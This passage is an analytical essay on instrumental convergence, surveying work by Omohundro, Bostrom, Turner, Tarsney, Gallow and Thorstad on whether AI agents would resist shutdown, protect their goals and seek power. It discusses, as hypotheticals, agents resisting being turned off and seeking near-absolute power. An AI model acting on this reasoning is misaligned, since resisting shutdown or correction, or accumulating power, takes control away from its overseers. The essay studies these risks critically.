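A forecaster could predict that the robot would resist being turned off without knowing exactly which goal it has. Suppose its makers have it count its chess wins in a memory register, and carelessly set it the goal of making that number as large as possible. As Omohundro pointed out, the robot could then raise the number directly, without playing. A forecaster who didn't know whether the makers had made this mistake couldn't predict whether the robot would play any chess. But the robot can't win games or raise the number once someone turns it off, so the forecaster could still predict that it would resist.

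Omohundro derived other drives from the ability to improve oneself. A system that makes its own algorithms more efficient performs better from then on, so one change can bring a very large benefit. A mistake that altered its goals would do lasting harm, judged by its current goals. Such a system therefore has reason to study itself before changing anything, to state its goals explicitly and to protect them. In the talk's example, an arsonist might try to persuade a book-loving agent to start burning books. The agent should resist because the result would be a disaster by its current goals.

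An agent does not always keep its goals unchanged. In a conflict, it might add a desire for revenge to its goals and let its rivals see this, because a rival who expects damaging retaliation is less likely to attack.

Omohundro defined drives as tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. To predict a particular machine's behavior from these drives, one must therefore know whether its designers tried to counteract them and whether they succeeded. Omohundro expected drives to be difficult to remove. If designers gave a system a revulsion against changing its own code, for example, it might build another agent to run the improved code.

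### Bostrom's list and its exceptions

In 2012, Bostrom stated the general thesis that some things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He paired this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, a forecaster can't infer from an agent's intelligence that it is kind or curious, but may still be able to predict the means it will use.

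Bostrom discussed five such means, and noted circumstances in which an agent might do without each of them:

| What the agent would pursue | Why many final goals call for it | When an agent might not pursue it |
|---|---|---|
| Its own survival | If it still exists, it can keep working towards its goal | Exact copies of it could carry on instead |
| Keeping its final goals | With different goals, it would later work towards something else | Part of a goal costs more to store than it is worth |
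| Better reasoning and more information | Better decisions are more likely to achieve the goal | It can get reliable advice from an expert |
| Better technology | It can achieve more with the same materials | Learning to use the technology costs too much |
| More resources | Almost any goal can make use of matter and energy | Rivals already hold everything within reach |

The sea squirt is Bostrom's example of an animal that stops needing intelligence. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, where it attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

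An agent with a modest goal may still want more than modest resources. Bostrom gives the example of an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to count them again and again. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but the agent will keep checking if using resources has no downside for it and it has no better use for them. This argument assumes that the agent wants the highest possible chance of success. An agent that satisfices, and considers 99 percent good enough, would stop after a check or two.

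Bostrom also thought that convergent reasons become more useful for prediction as agents become more intelligent, because they are more likely to recognise what would serve their goals. The chess player who might have taken a bribe was probably trying to lose, so greater skill made a win less likely. Suppose instead that a forecaster is 95 percent sure that an agent has a goal that requires it to keep running. As the agent's skill grows, the probability that it will keep running approaches 95 percent or more.

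### Pipes and cables in an alien machine

One can also reason in reverse, inferring from the means someone used that they had a goal, without knowing what it was. *Vingean uncertainty*, the Arbital article that introduced RandomBlue, gives the example of finding a giant alien machine with pipes made of hard metal, which keeps its shape, and superconducting cables, which carry electricity very efficiently. We could guess that its builders were highly intelligent even if we had no idea what they used the electricity for. The article concludes that we may be surer of an agent's instrumental strategies than of its goals.

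To admire the cable, we have to guess only that its builders wanted electricity to reach the other end. That guess is safe because moving energy is useful for so many purposes. In the example of the ten coins, nobody could judge an agent's ability without knowing how it wanted the coins to lie. A row of ten heads is useful for hardly anything, so it gives us no similar reason to guess what the agent wanted.

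The inference assumes that the builders' aims stay fairly constant, since durable pipes would be little use to someone whose aims changed every second. The pipes also don't prove that anyone designed them. Arteries are excellent pipes, and natural selection produced them without foresight. The machine is therefore stronger evidence that some process selected its parts for their function than that a superhuman mind did.

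A visitor could still use the inference to predict what the builders would do. If the visitor cut a cable while the builders were nearby, the builders would probably repair it or reroute the current. The visitor could expect this without knowing whether the machine was a factory, a temple or a weapon.

### One destination now or a choice later

We can quantify this kind of forecast if we make some assumptions about what it means to know nothing of an agent's goals. Suppose a stranger at a railway station can take either of two free trains. One goes only to the coast, and the other goes to a junction where the stranger can choose a connection to any of nine inland towns.

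The forecaster represents each destination's value to the stranger by a number, its utility. To express ignorance, they treat the ten utilities as independent draws from one continuous distribution. Two draws from a continuous distribution are almost certain to differ, so exactly one destination is the best. Each of the ten is equally likely to be that one, because the forecaster treats them all alike. The stranger takes the train to the coast only if the coast is the best, which has a probability of 1 in 10, and otherwise goes to the junction. With k towns beyond the junction, the probability is

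P(the stranger goes to the junction) = k / (k + 1)

| Towns beyond the junction | Chance that the stranger goes there |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 99 | 99% |

The result is the same for any continuous distribution. With nine towns, the forecaster can be 90 percent sure that the stranger will pass through the junction while giving each town only a 10 percent chance of being the destination.

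If the train to the junction costs more, the forecaster also needs to know how strongly the stranger prefers some destinations to others. Suppose each destination's utility is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and paying the extra fare reduces the stranger's utility by 0.2. The stranger will pay it only if the best of the nine towns has a utility more than 0.2 above the coast's, which happens 70 percent of the time. If the extra fare reduces utility by 0.5, the probability falls to 40 percent.

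### What holds for most reward functions

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves related results for a much larger class of situations. It considers Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves among a finite number of states, and the chance of reaching each next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. The reward depends only on the state, and the agent follows the policy that earns the most reward.

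There are infinitely many reward functions, so one can't find out what "most" of them favour by counting them. Turner and colleagues instead take any one reward function and count the ways to reassign its rewards among the states.

Suppose a robot can shut down for good, or stay on and then settle permanently in either the library or the garden. The rewards for these three final states are 5, 2 and 0 in some order, and the robot cares only about its long-run average reward. Of the six ways to assign the rewards, two give the 5 to shutdown and four give it to the library or the garden. Staying on is therefore the best choice in four of the six cases, which Turner and colleagues compare to winning a vote.

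Shutdown can't win the vote, whatever the three rewards are. If an assignment gives shutdown the highest reward, swapping that reward with the library's gives the library the highest reward, and the robot should then stay on. Different assignments remain different after the swap, so each vote for shutdown has its own matching vote for staying on. Assignments that give the garden the highest reward can only add votes for staying on.

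The general proof also relies on such swaps. One action offers at least as many options as another if, after some swap of states, everything the agent could do after the second action is also possible after the first. When the environment has this symmetry, and the states each action leads to meet some further conditions, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions, however little the agent cares about the future. The symmetry is hard to satisfy exactly, but a less demanding version is enough for agents that maximise average reward over unlimited time, because only the states they can end up in affect that average.

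In Pac-Man, for example, moving into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. For most reward functions over the game's states, including ones unrelated to the usual score, an agent that maximises its average reward should avoid dying immediately.

Turner and colleagues also define the power of a state s, as the average over possible reward functions of how well the agent could do from there:

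power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average of (V\*(s) − R(s))

Here γ is the weight the agent gives to each step's reward relative to the previous step's, V\*(s) is the largest total reward it can earn starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s. The factor in front converts the total into a reward per step. If rewards are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of ½. A state where it can stay or move to one other state and remain there has a power of ⅔, the average value of the larger of two such rewards. The agent won't always seek more power, because in some environments doing so earns less reward under most reward functions.

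The results suggest that optimal agents will tend not to break a vase straight away, because doing so would rule out every future in which it is intact. The robot in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* does break a vase to save a little time, but it cares only about moving its box. Randomly reassigned rewards will usually make an agent care whether the vase is whole. An agent whose goals we don't know may be indifferent to most things, and a model that gives it preferences about everything will then make it look more careful than it is.

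Turner and colleagues proved their results only for optimal agents in finite environments, and only conjectured that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Tadepalli, extended the approach to many other ways of making decisions. But in 2023 Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a blog post about the earlier work, calling the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He explained that the post gives a very unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in training. A trained agent does not necessarily want the reward it was trained on, so counting reward functions may be of little use in predicting the goals agents actually have.

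### The random agent

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney avoided this assumption about rewards. His agent goes through a series of choices and chance events that ends in one of a finite number of outcomes (at least three). It cares only about the final outcome. Each plan gives it a lottery, meaning a probability for each outcome, and it chooses the plan with the highest expected utility. Tarsney doubted the usual argument that any sufficiently advanced agent must choose this way, but he adopted the assumption because it is standard and leaves open which outcomes the agent prefers.

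A random agent is one whose utilities are unknown to the forecaster, who treats them as a draw from some probability distribution. Tarsney required only three things of the distribution:

- It is symmetric, so any assignment of utilities to outcomes is exactly as likely as the same utilities in a different order.
- It is regular, so no range of possible utility functions has zero probability.
- It is almost surely non-uniform, so the probability that the agent values every outcome equally is zero. An agent like that would have no goals.

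Independent draws that could fall anywhere between 0 and 1 meet these conditions, but so do many other distributions, including ones in which most agents find nearly every outcome good, or nearly every outcome bad.

Suppose the agent can choose between two positions, and the forecaster has a ranking that puts one above the other. Tarsney calls a ranking weakly convergent if a random agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower one, strictly convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose the higher position, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. In each case, the condition on the agent's choice must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

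### Power as a wider range of lotteries

Tarsney then defined power by the lotteries that a position offers. In the simplest version, called inclusion, one position gives more power than another if it offers all of the other's lotteries and at least one more. Proposition 1 shows that this ranking is strictly but not absolutely convergent.

Suppose one station has free trains to three towns, and a second has free trains to only two of them. An agent that likes the third town best will go to the first station. Any other agent can do equally well at either station, so it chooses at random. If no two towns are tied and each is equally likely to be the agent's favorite, the probability of choosing the first station is ⅓ + ⅔ × ½ = ⅔.

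No agent strictly prefers the smaller set, because an agent can ignore any extra lotteries in the larger one. To prove that some agents strictly prefer the larger set, take a lottery that only the larger set contains. An agent can choose among its plans at random, so the lotteries in the smaller set form a solid shape with no dents or holes. A flat surface can separate such a shape from any point outside it. The direction of that surface gives a set of utilities for which the extra lottery is better than everything in the smaller set. The lottery remains better if the utilities change slightly, and by regularity the agent has some chance of having utilities in that range.

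Interiority is a more demanding version of power. One position ranks above another in interiority if an agent in the higher position can start from any lottery the lower one offers and shift at least a little probability from any possible outcome to any other. Proposition 2 shows that this ranking is absolutely convergent.

For example, suppose an agent without money faces three outcomes, each with probability ⅓, whatever it does. With money, it could raise any outcome it chose to ½ and leave the other two at ¼. If its utilities are 1, 0.5 and 0, the money raises its expected utility from 0.5 to 0.625. Any agent that doesn't value all three outcomes equally would also gain, because it could make the outcome it likes most more likely. The proof of Proposition 2 works the same way.

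An agent will accept some risk to get power of this kind. If trying to get the money has a probability p of guaranteeing this agent's worst outcome, it should still try as long as (1 − p) × 0.625 is more than 0.5, which is true when p is below 20 percent. Tarsney considered this one reason the propositions matter even though they are easy to prove. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow had warned that a similar definition of power makes the convergence thesis true but uninteresting.

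### Survival, information and resources

Tarsney's propositions support some items on Bostrom's list. An agent that ceases to exist can no longer act, so it has only one lottery left. If it survives, it can get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, or choose any of the others its actions make possible. Survival therefore gives it more power by inclusion, and usually by interiority as well. This assumes that an agent that does nothing has the same effect on the world as no agent.

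Free information can't remove any of the lotteries available to an agent, because the agent can ignore it. Suppose a driver knows that either the bridge or the tunnel is closed, but not which. Either choice gives them a 50 percent chance of getting across the river. With a free traffic report, they could be certain of crossing or, if they wanted an excuse for missing a meeting, certain of getting stuck. They could also ignore the report and keep the 50 percent chance. Tarsney relates this to Good's theorem that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that maximises it.

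The case for resources is weaker, as Tarsney acknowledged. Money, energy or computing power increases an agent's power by interiority only if it helps with every goal, and no real resource quite does. A forecaster also has to know what counts as a resource in the domain. For example, extra pieces are an advantage in ordinary chess but not in suicide chess.

Most real choices close off some options while opening others, so neither version of power applies to them exactly. Even the stranger who goes to the junction gives up the coast. Tarsney therefore also considered a version in which outcomes can be swapped, as in the robot example. In this version, one position gives more power than another if it offers a rearranged copy of what the other offers, plus something more. A random agent is at least as likely to choose the position with more power as the other one, but not always more likely.

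An agent whose goals are unknown is not always more likely to choose the position that gives it more power. Suppose the left path gives outcomes X, Y and Z probabilities of ½, ⅓ and ⅙, while the right path offers a choice between two lotteries, with probabilities of ⅓, ½ and ⅙ or ⅙, ⅔ and ⅙. Swapping X and Y in the left path's lottery produces the first of these, so the right path offers a rearranged copy of the left path's only option, plus another lottery. But Z has the same probability throughout, so the agent goes left if it prefers X to Y and right if it prefers Y to X. By symmetry, these preferences are equally likely, so the extra lottery doesn't make the agent more likely to go right. Tarsney proved that the agent is more likely to choose the position with more power if the rearranged copy of the other position's options lies entirely inside its range, with room to spare in every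 direction.

### A veto or a nomination

These rankings cannot be extended to every pair of positions, according to Tarsney's Proposition 5. Suppose a committee will fill a post by lot from three candidates, and offers an agent either a veto or a nomination. The veto lets the agent remove one candidate, leaving the other two with a chance of ½ each. The nomination lets it raise one candidate's chance to ⅗, leaving the other two with ⅕ each.

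An agent that is easy to please might consider two candidates perfect, with a utility of 1, and the third useless, with a utility of 0. It can veto the useless one to guarantee a good result. If it instead nominates one of the good candidates, that candidate wins with probability ⅗ and the other good one with probability ⅕, so its expected utility is only ⅘. An agent that is hard to please might consider one candidate perfect and the other two useless. It gets its favourite with probability ½ if it vetoes a useless candidate and ⅗ if it nominates the favourite.

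| Agent | Expected utility of a veto | Expected utility of a nomination |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please, with two good candidates | 1 | ⅘ |
| Hard to please, with one good candidate | ½ | ⅗ |

A distribution can meet Tarsney's three conditions and still make almost every agent easy to please, or almost every agent hard to please. Any ranking that puts the veto above the nomination fails when almost every agent is hard to please, and the reverse ranking fails when almost every agent is easy to please. So a ranking that covers every pair of positions can't be even weakly convergent.

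Measuring power with a number doesn't solve the problem. Tarsney considered averaging the highest probability that an agent could give to each event. With a veto, the agent can give any one candidate a ½ chance of getting the job and any pair of candidates a certainty that one of them will get it. With a nomination, the probabilities are ⅗ and ⅘. If we leave out events that are certain or impossible whatever the agent does, the veto averages 0.75 and the nomination 0.70. The veto gives more power by this measure, but an agent that is hard to please will still choose the nomination.

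A forecaster who doesn't know which candidate the agent prefers can still predict its choice, given some evidence about how much it values its middle candidate relative to the other two. Suppose its utilities for the best, middle and worst candidates are 1, m and 0. The veto is then worth (1 + m)/2 and the nomination ⅗ + m/5, so the agent should choose the veto if m is greater than ⅓. If the three utilities are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1 before this rescaling, m is greater than ⅓ two times in three.

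### Within reach of near-absolute power

The problem is much less serious when one position offers almost complete control. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. A position with absolute power offers every lottery available from any other position, so no agent that maximises expected utility can do better elsewhere. No real agent is likely to have absolute power, but expected utility changes only slightly when probabilities change slightly, so near-absolute power is almost as attractive.

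Suppose the committee also offers the agent almost complete control over the appointment. The agent could then give one candidate a 98 percent chance and each of the others a 1 percent chance.

| Agent | Veto | Nomination | Near-absolute power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Hard to please | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.98 |

An agent that is hard to please gains much from a veto, and even one that is easy to please gains slightly. Tarsney makes the same exception for agents that can already expect a very good result without more power. The exception is small here, since an agent with utilities of 1, m and 0 would refuse near-absolute power only if m were above about 0.98. If the utilities are independent and evenly spread, the forecaster could be about 98 percent sure that the agent would choose near-absolute power.

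When an agent must give something up to seek power, or might fail to get it, its alternatives matter more. Suppose success gives it a utility of 1 and failure gives it 0. It should try if its chance of success is greater than the utility it expects without trying. An agent that expects 0.9 without trying should try only if its chance of success is above 90 percent. An agent that wants just one of a thousand equally likely outcomes expects 0.001 without trying, so it should try even if its chance of success is only 1 percent.

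A forecaster who doesn't know an agent's goals has to know more about its capability and circumstances. Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to be much more useful for predicting superhuman agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power than for predicting agents in a world like today's. Even the most powerful people now have many rivals, and seeking power is risky and can mean giving up a quiet private life.

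Tarsney's results apply to agents whose goals are as unpredictable as a random draw, and Tarsney didn't claim that real AI systems will have such goals. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the leading defences of instrumental convergence don't show that AI systems would pursue power to the point of catastrophe.

### Predicting means without ends

Instrumental convergence lets us predict an intermediate outcome of an agent's actions. We might predict, for instance, that in ten years the agent will still be running, with the same final goals and more computing power than it has now. We still wouldn't know how it will get there or what it will do afterwards. Bostrom warned that a superintelligence might pursue even a convergent goal by a method nobody had thought of, perhaps using undiscovered physics.

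Knowing what means an agent will acquire may not help predict how it will use them. The mill's neighbour can become certain that the developer will get her loan and planning permission. But if she would need both for any of the three projects and is equally likely to get them for each, seeing her get them is no evidence for one project over another. The neighbour should still think flats more likely than a hotel by 50 to 30.

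A forecaster also can't tell from convergence how long an agent will keep using the same means. Bostrom described an agent whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi. It might cooperate with people while that is the best way to get more digits. If it later expected to get more by destroying humanity, it would do that instead, even though its final goal hadn't changed. A forecaster who had mistaken its years of cooperation for its final goal would be badly wrong.

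A forecast that one agent will gain power also doesn't imply that others will lose it. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza together. They all prefer mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so deferential that if anyone suggested other toppings, the rest would agree. Each therefore has absolute power over the pizza, and none has taken it from the others. If they wanted different toppings and refused to give way, one person could be sure of getting mushrooms only if the others couldn't prevent it.

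## What do forecasts from instrumental convergence still take for granted?

A forecaster who relies on instrumental convergence doesn't need to know an agent's final goals, but must still assign probabilities to them. Tarsney did this by treating the agent's utilities as a random draw that favours no outcome over any other. Dmitri Gallow also drew an agent's desires at random, under somewhat different assumptions, and found much less convergence.

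### What it means to know nothing about a goal

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines a superintelligent agent and all the ways the world might turn out, as far as the agent knows. A number represents how well each of these worlds would satisfy the agent's desires. The forecaster doesn't know the numbers but assumes three things about them:

- The forecaster expects every world to satisfy the agent equally well.
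- The number for a world is as likely to be a given amount above that expectation as the same amount below it.
- Learning how much the agent likes some worlds reveals nothing about how much it likes the others.

In most of Gallow's analysis, a world also includes what the agent did to bring it about. Going to the coast by train and going there by bus therefore lead to different worlds, and the agent may love one and hate the other.

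On these assumptions, an agent that faces a single choice between two actions is equally likely to prefer either, whatever they lead to. With three or more actions, the probabilities can differ slightly. Suppose a stranger can take one of three trains. Two go to known towns, and the third goes to one of two other towns, depending on a coin toss after departure. If the stranger's liking for each town comes from the same bell curve, the value of the third train is an average of two draws, so it is less likely to be very high or very low. The stranger will choose it about 30 percent of the time and each of the others about 35 percent. If the third train could end up in any of a hundred towns, the stranger would choose it about 25 percent of the time. Gallow proved that this probability can't fall below 25 percent, because each of n actions has at least a 1 in 2^(n−1) chance of being the best.

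Gallow calls this a bias towards leaving less to chance, and doubts that it favours the means on Bostrom's list. An agent can't know what it would choose after becoming more intelligent, so improving its own mind may leave more to chance. A disruptive agent might make the future more predictable by ending its own life.

When an agent makes a series of choices, it also tends to keep later choices open. In Gallow's example, an agent can take today's prize and end the game, or wait for a different prize tomorrow. It will probably wait, for the same reason the stranger in the earlier example probably went to the junction.

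This is not a bias towards survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a 1 in 6 chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again, up to a limit of ten rounds. Only one of its eleven possible plans is to take the safe option at once, so an agent that settles on a whole plan in advance will probably play at least once. In the model, being dead after the third round is one more outcome that the agent might happen to want.

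Gallow confirmed one item on Bostrom's list, a bias towards keeping one's current desires. In a simple case, an agent can either keep its desires and then choose between prizes A and B, or adopt new desires that will make it choose A. Keeping its desires leaves two possible worlds, while changing them leaves only one. If the agent's liking for each of these three worlds is drawn from the same distribution, it will keep its desires two times in three. Gallow found no such bias towards survival, better reasoning, better technology or more resources.

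### Similar outcomes and similar plans

Real agents seldom value each outcome independently of the others. Someone who would love a house by the sea bought with savings would probably also love it if they bought it with a loan. In Gallow's model these are separate worlds with independent values, so money can hardly serve as a means to a house that the agent wants however it is paid for. Tarsney does not assume independence, and his outcomes need not include how the agent reached them.

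We can calculate how much this matters in a simple case. Without money, an agent gets one of two prizes by coin toss. If it first earns some money, it can choose between them. We again draw all the values from a bell curve, and the correlation in the table is between how much the agent values a prize when it wins it by chance and how much it values the same prize when it buys it.

| Correlation | Chance that the agent earns the money first |
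|---|---|
| 0, as Gallow assumes | 70% |
| 0.5 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 87% |
| 1, the agent cares only about the prize | 100% |

In an online discussion of his paper, Gallow reasonably asked his critics for a better way to assign probabilities to an agent's possible desires. A forecaster who assumes that the agent values similar outcomes similarly must decide which outcomes the agent would consider similar, and some agents might care a great deal about a difference such as whether they had to borrow. The assumption is reasonable for most goals people can think of, but it is still a claim about what the agent wants.

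Gallow also warned against confusing "more likely than something else" with "likely". If asked for a number between one and a billion, he is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but he is very unlikely to say either. The warning is correct for single plans, but forecasters usually care about large classes of plans. If an agent is equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans, and 900 of them begin by raising money, each plan has a 0.1 percent chance of being chosen, but there is a 90 percent chance that the agent will raise money.

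To forecast from instrumental convergence, one has to know what share of the agent's plans begin by raising money. Gallow assigned probabilities to the desires an agent might have, but he knew of no natural way to do the same for the decisions it might face. When a reader complained that none of his models included actions like those on Bostrom's list, Gallow replied that he had wanted to prove things about every decision, not about a particular one. But we can't learn from such results how often money is useful in real decisions, which depends on the domain.

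### From useful to pursued

Bostrom argues that because certain things would help most agents, many agents will pursue them. Gallow objects that although being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, he isn't likely to try to become one, because it would take too much time and might not work. Likewise, an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be late if it stopped to improve its own mind.

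Gallow argues that anyone who assumes gathering resources would have little downside for a superintelligence is assuming something about its desires, because a downside is something the agent doesn't want. A more capable agent will need less time to earn a million pounds, but a forecaster still has to know how much the agent minds the delay.

Thorstad distinguishes three claims that people often run together:

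- Goal Realization: some things would make a wide range of goals more likely to succeed.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank for it, and fewer still want to rule the world. So a forecaster who knows only that power is useful to an agent can't tell how much power it will seek or what it will give up to get it.

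An agent's goals can also differ from what people want without being dangerous. Thorstad's example is a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. To expect a catastrophe, one must think the agent gives far too little weight to human disempowerment, or values something else enough to outweigh disempowerment. Thorstad doubts that this will happen by default. Well-known cases of agents learning the wrong goal, such as one that hoarded keys when it should have opened chests, mostly involve very simple systems.

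Thorstad also asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. In its answer, it refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research. This shows that the model can recognise an objection to the plan, but it is much weaker evidence that a model will act on such objections, since Li and colleagues found that models often broke rules and afterwards judged their own conduct unethical.

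### Counting goals and learning them

Turner and colleagues proved that keeping options open is best for most reward functions. Thorstad raises three objections to using this theorem to infer that an agent will pursue something because it would be useful.

An agent can avoid shutdown without seeking to disempower anyone. It might be putting itself in the best position to achieve some other goal, such as saving the whales. If an agent already wants to take over, its reasons to stay switched on help explain why people might be unable to stop it, but they don't explain why it would want to take over.

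Thorstad's Dreamland objection concerns how to count options. Designers could replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If agents really would go, designers have an easy way to make them safe. But a sophisticated agent might see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them alike. In that case, we can infer little from the number of states, and the fact that shutdown is a single state is no longer a good reason to expect an agent to avoid it.

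The same problem affects forecasts about the stranger at the railway station, who could go to the coast or to a junction with nine inland towns. A forecaster who counts the coast as one destination gives it a probability of 10 percent. If the forecaster instead lists 99 beaches there as separate destinations the stranger can choose among, the probability rises to 99/108, or about 92 percent, even though the forecaster has learned nothing about the stranger.

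Part of the argument for keeping options open doesn't depend on such counts. If an agent can enter Dreamland tomorrow as easily as today, staying out today removes none of its options. Then Tarsney's result for positions that offer everything another position does, and more, applies however one divides up the states. This reply fails if staying out today prevents the agent from entering later, or if the agent loses something by waiting.

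Thorstad's third objection is that swapping the rewards in an agent's reward function tells us little about what that agent will do. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the two values were swapped, he would rob her, but he could not easily have ended up with those values. Adding blackmail and murder to his options makes most ways of reassigning his values favour a crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit one.

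Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar have tried to connect the counting to training, in a model that Thorstad (2026) discusses in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that would make it behave optimally in the situations it met in training. In a new situation, a reward function that favours shutdown is then no more likely than one that favours some other state the agent could keep returning to. Shutdown therefore becomes less likely as the number of such states grows.

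Thorstad objects that agents learn general features of situations. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will probably not steal an albino snake, even if they have never seen one before and could do many things with it. This is a good reason to reject the equal probabilities, but it doesn't show that an agent will learn the lesson its designers intended. A model that has learned to pass checks may apply that lesson to new checks just as reliably.

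The best defence of counting is that it describes the forecaster's ignorance, not how agents come to have their goals. Thorstad knows a great deal about himself, so he is confident that he won't rob the old lady. A forecaster who knows as much about a machine should use that knowledge and doesn't need to rely on convergence. Tarsney argues that, for a forecaster who lacks such knowledge, an agent is no more likely to be averse to power for its own sake than attracted to it.

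Suppose that 20 percent of possible agents refuse power on principle, 20 percent seek it for its own sake, and the other 60 percent judge it by its usefulness and seek it nine times in ten. The chance that the agent seeks power is then 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74. If all agents judged power by its usefulness, the chance would be 0.9, so convergence is less informative here, but the forecast still favours power. If the forecaster learns that training makes 60 percent of agents refuse power on principle and only 5 percent seek it for its own sake, the chance falls to 0.05 + 0.35 × 0.9, or about 0.37.

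Tarsney allows that real AI systems could be predictably averse to seeking power, but notes that even a 50 percent chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. Thorstad's objections may therefore weaken a forecast of catastrophe considerably without making it safe to forecast that no catastrophe will occur.

### An agent that hears a request to stop

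Survival is the item on Bostrom's list that most forecasters find obvious. Thorstad points out that an agent may have several goals, and that staying switched on may serve some but conflict with others, such as respecting people's wishes. He gives the example of his dog, which likes to eat disgusting things on walks but drops them when told to. The dog prefers eating them to not eating them, but once given the order, it also prefers obeying to disobeying.

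A request to shut down can also change what an agent believes. Suppose an agent values continuing its work without disaster at 1, stopping at 0 and causing a disaster at −100. If it thinks its work has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a disaster, the expected value of continuing is 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 100, or about 0.9, so it continues. If its operators urgently ask it to stop, it may conclude that they have seen a danger and raise its estimate to 5 percent. The expected value of continuing is then 0.95 − 5 = −4.05, so it stops.

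This works only if the agent wants to avoid the same disaster as its operators. Omohundro's chess robot, which cares only about chess, would learn from the request that its operators were worried but would have no reason to share that worry. A forecaster therefore has to know something about these agents' final goals to predict which of them will resist.

### Must a rational agent keep its goals?

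*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) also challenges the claim that agents will protect their final goals, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require them to. An agent is instrumentally irrational if it fails to take the necessary means to a goal it has. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so failing to pursue it afterwards is not instrumentally irrational.

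In one example, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. She abandons this goal on Monday night and declines a slice on Tuesday. She no longer has the goal by then, so she hasn't failed to achieve any goal of hers.

A critic replied with another example. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish. The critic argued that deciding not to press it would be irrational, because she still wants a blue wall when she makes the choice that prevents it. Southan answered that Marian can foresee that the wall will stay unpainted, but also that she will no longer have the goal by then. In his view, she fails to achieve the goal but doesn't fail by her own goals, because this one is no longer hers.

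The disagreement is about how an agent judges a future in which its goals have changed. Suppose an agent wants paperclips and will make 10 today. If it keeps its goal, it will make 10 more tomorrow. If it switches to wanting cakes, which are easier to make, it will make 30 cakes tomorrow and no paperclips.

| How the agent scores the two days | Keeps its goal | Switches to cakes |
|---|---|---|
| By the goal it has today | 20 | 10 |
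| By whichever goal it has each day | 20 | 40 |

An agent that scores every day by today's goal will protect that goal, while an agent that scores each day by that day's goal will replace its goal with an easier one. Southan's argument concerns a third kind of agent, which doesn't count an unmet goal as a failure once it has dropped that goal. This agent has no instrumental reason to keep or change its goal.

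Omohundro's book-loving agent judges the future by its present goal, so it resists becoming a book-burner. Critics of the timing problem think we are likely to build such agents, because people are roughly like this and current AI systems seem to be too. Southan found this plausible but replied that the argument relies on evidence about particular kinds of agent. Bostrom and Omohundro had wanted a conclusion that would hold even for a superintelligence unlike anything we know.

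The timing problem therefore shows that a forecaster can't predict that an agent will keep its goals just from knowing that it is rational, though it doesn't imply that agents will abandon their goals. A mistake about whether the agent will keep its goals may not affect a forecast for next week, but it may make a forecast wrong if it says the agent will spend the next ten years gathering resources for the same purpose.

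### What it means to promote a goal

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin asks what people mean when they say that gathering resources "promotes" nearly any goal. He reconstructs Bostrom's argument as follows: an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of its goals. Acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal a superintelligence might have, so almost any superintelligence has an instrumental reason to acquire them.

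Forecasts from instrumental convergence take for granted an account of what it means for an action to promote a goal. Someone who wants to stay dry has a reason to put up an umbrella, but not if it is full of holes. It is harder to judge whether acquiring extreme amounts of resources would promote an agent's goals without defining promotion. Sharadin considers two definitions from the philosophical literature. On the first, an action promotes a goal by making its achievement more probable. On the second, an action promotes a goal by fitting with it. He argues that neither definition supports Bostrom's alarming conclusion, and that accepting either weakens the case for it.

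The definition based on probability doesn't specify what to compare the action with. Suppose the developer who bought the mill has a 10 percent chance of getting her flats if she does nothing, 60 percent if she borrows money, and 80 percent if she finds a partner who already has the money. Borrowing raises her chance compared with doing nothing but lowers it compared with finding a partner. Even if we agree that she has a reason to borrow, she will probably choose the partner.

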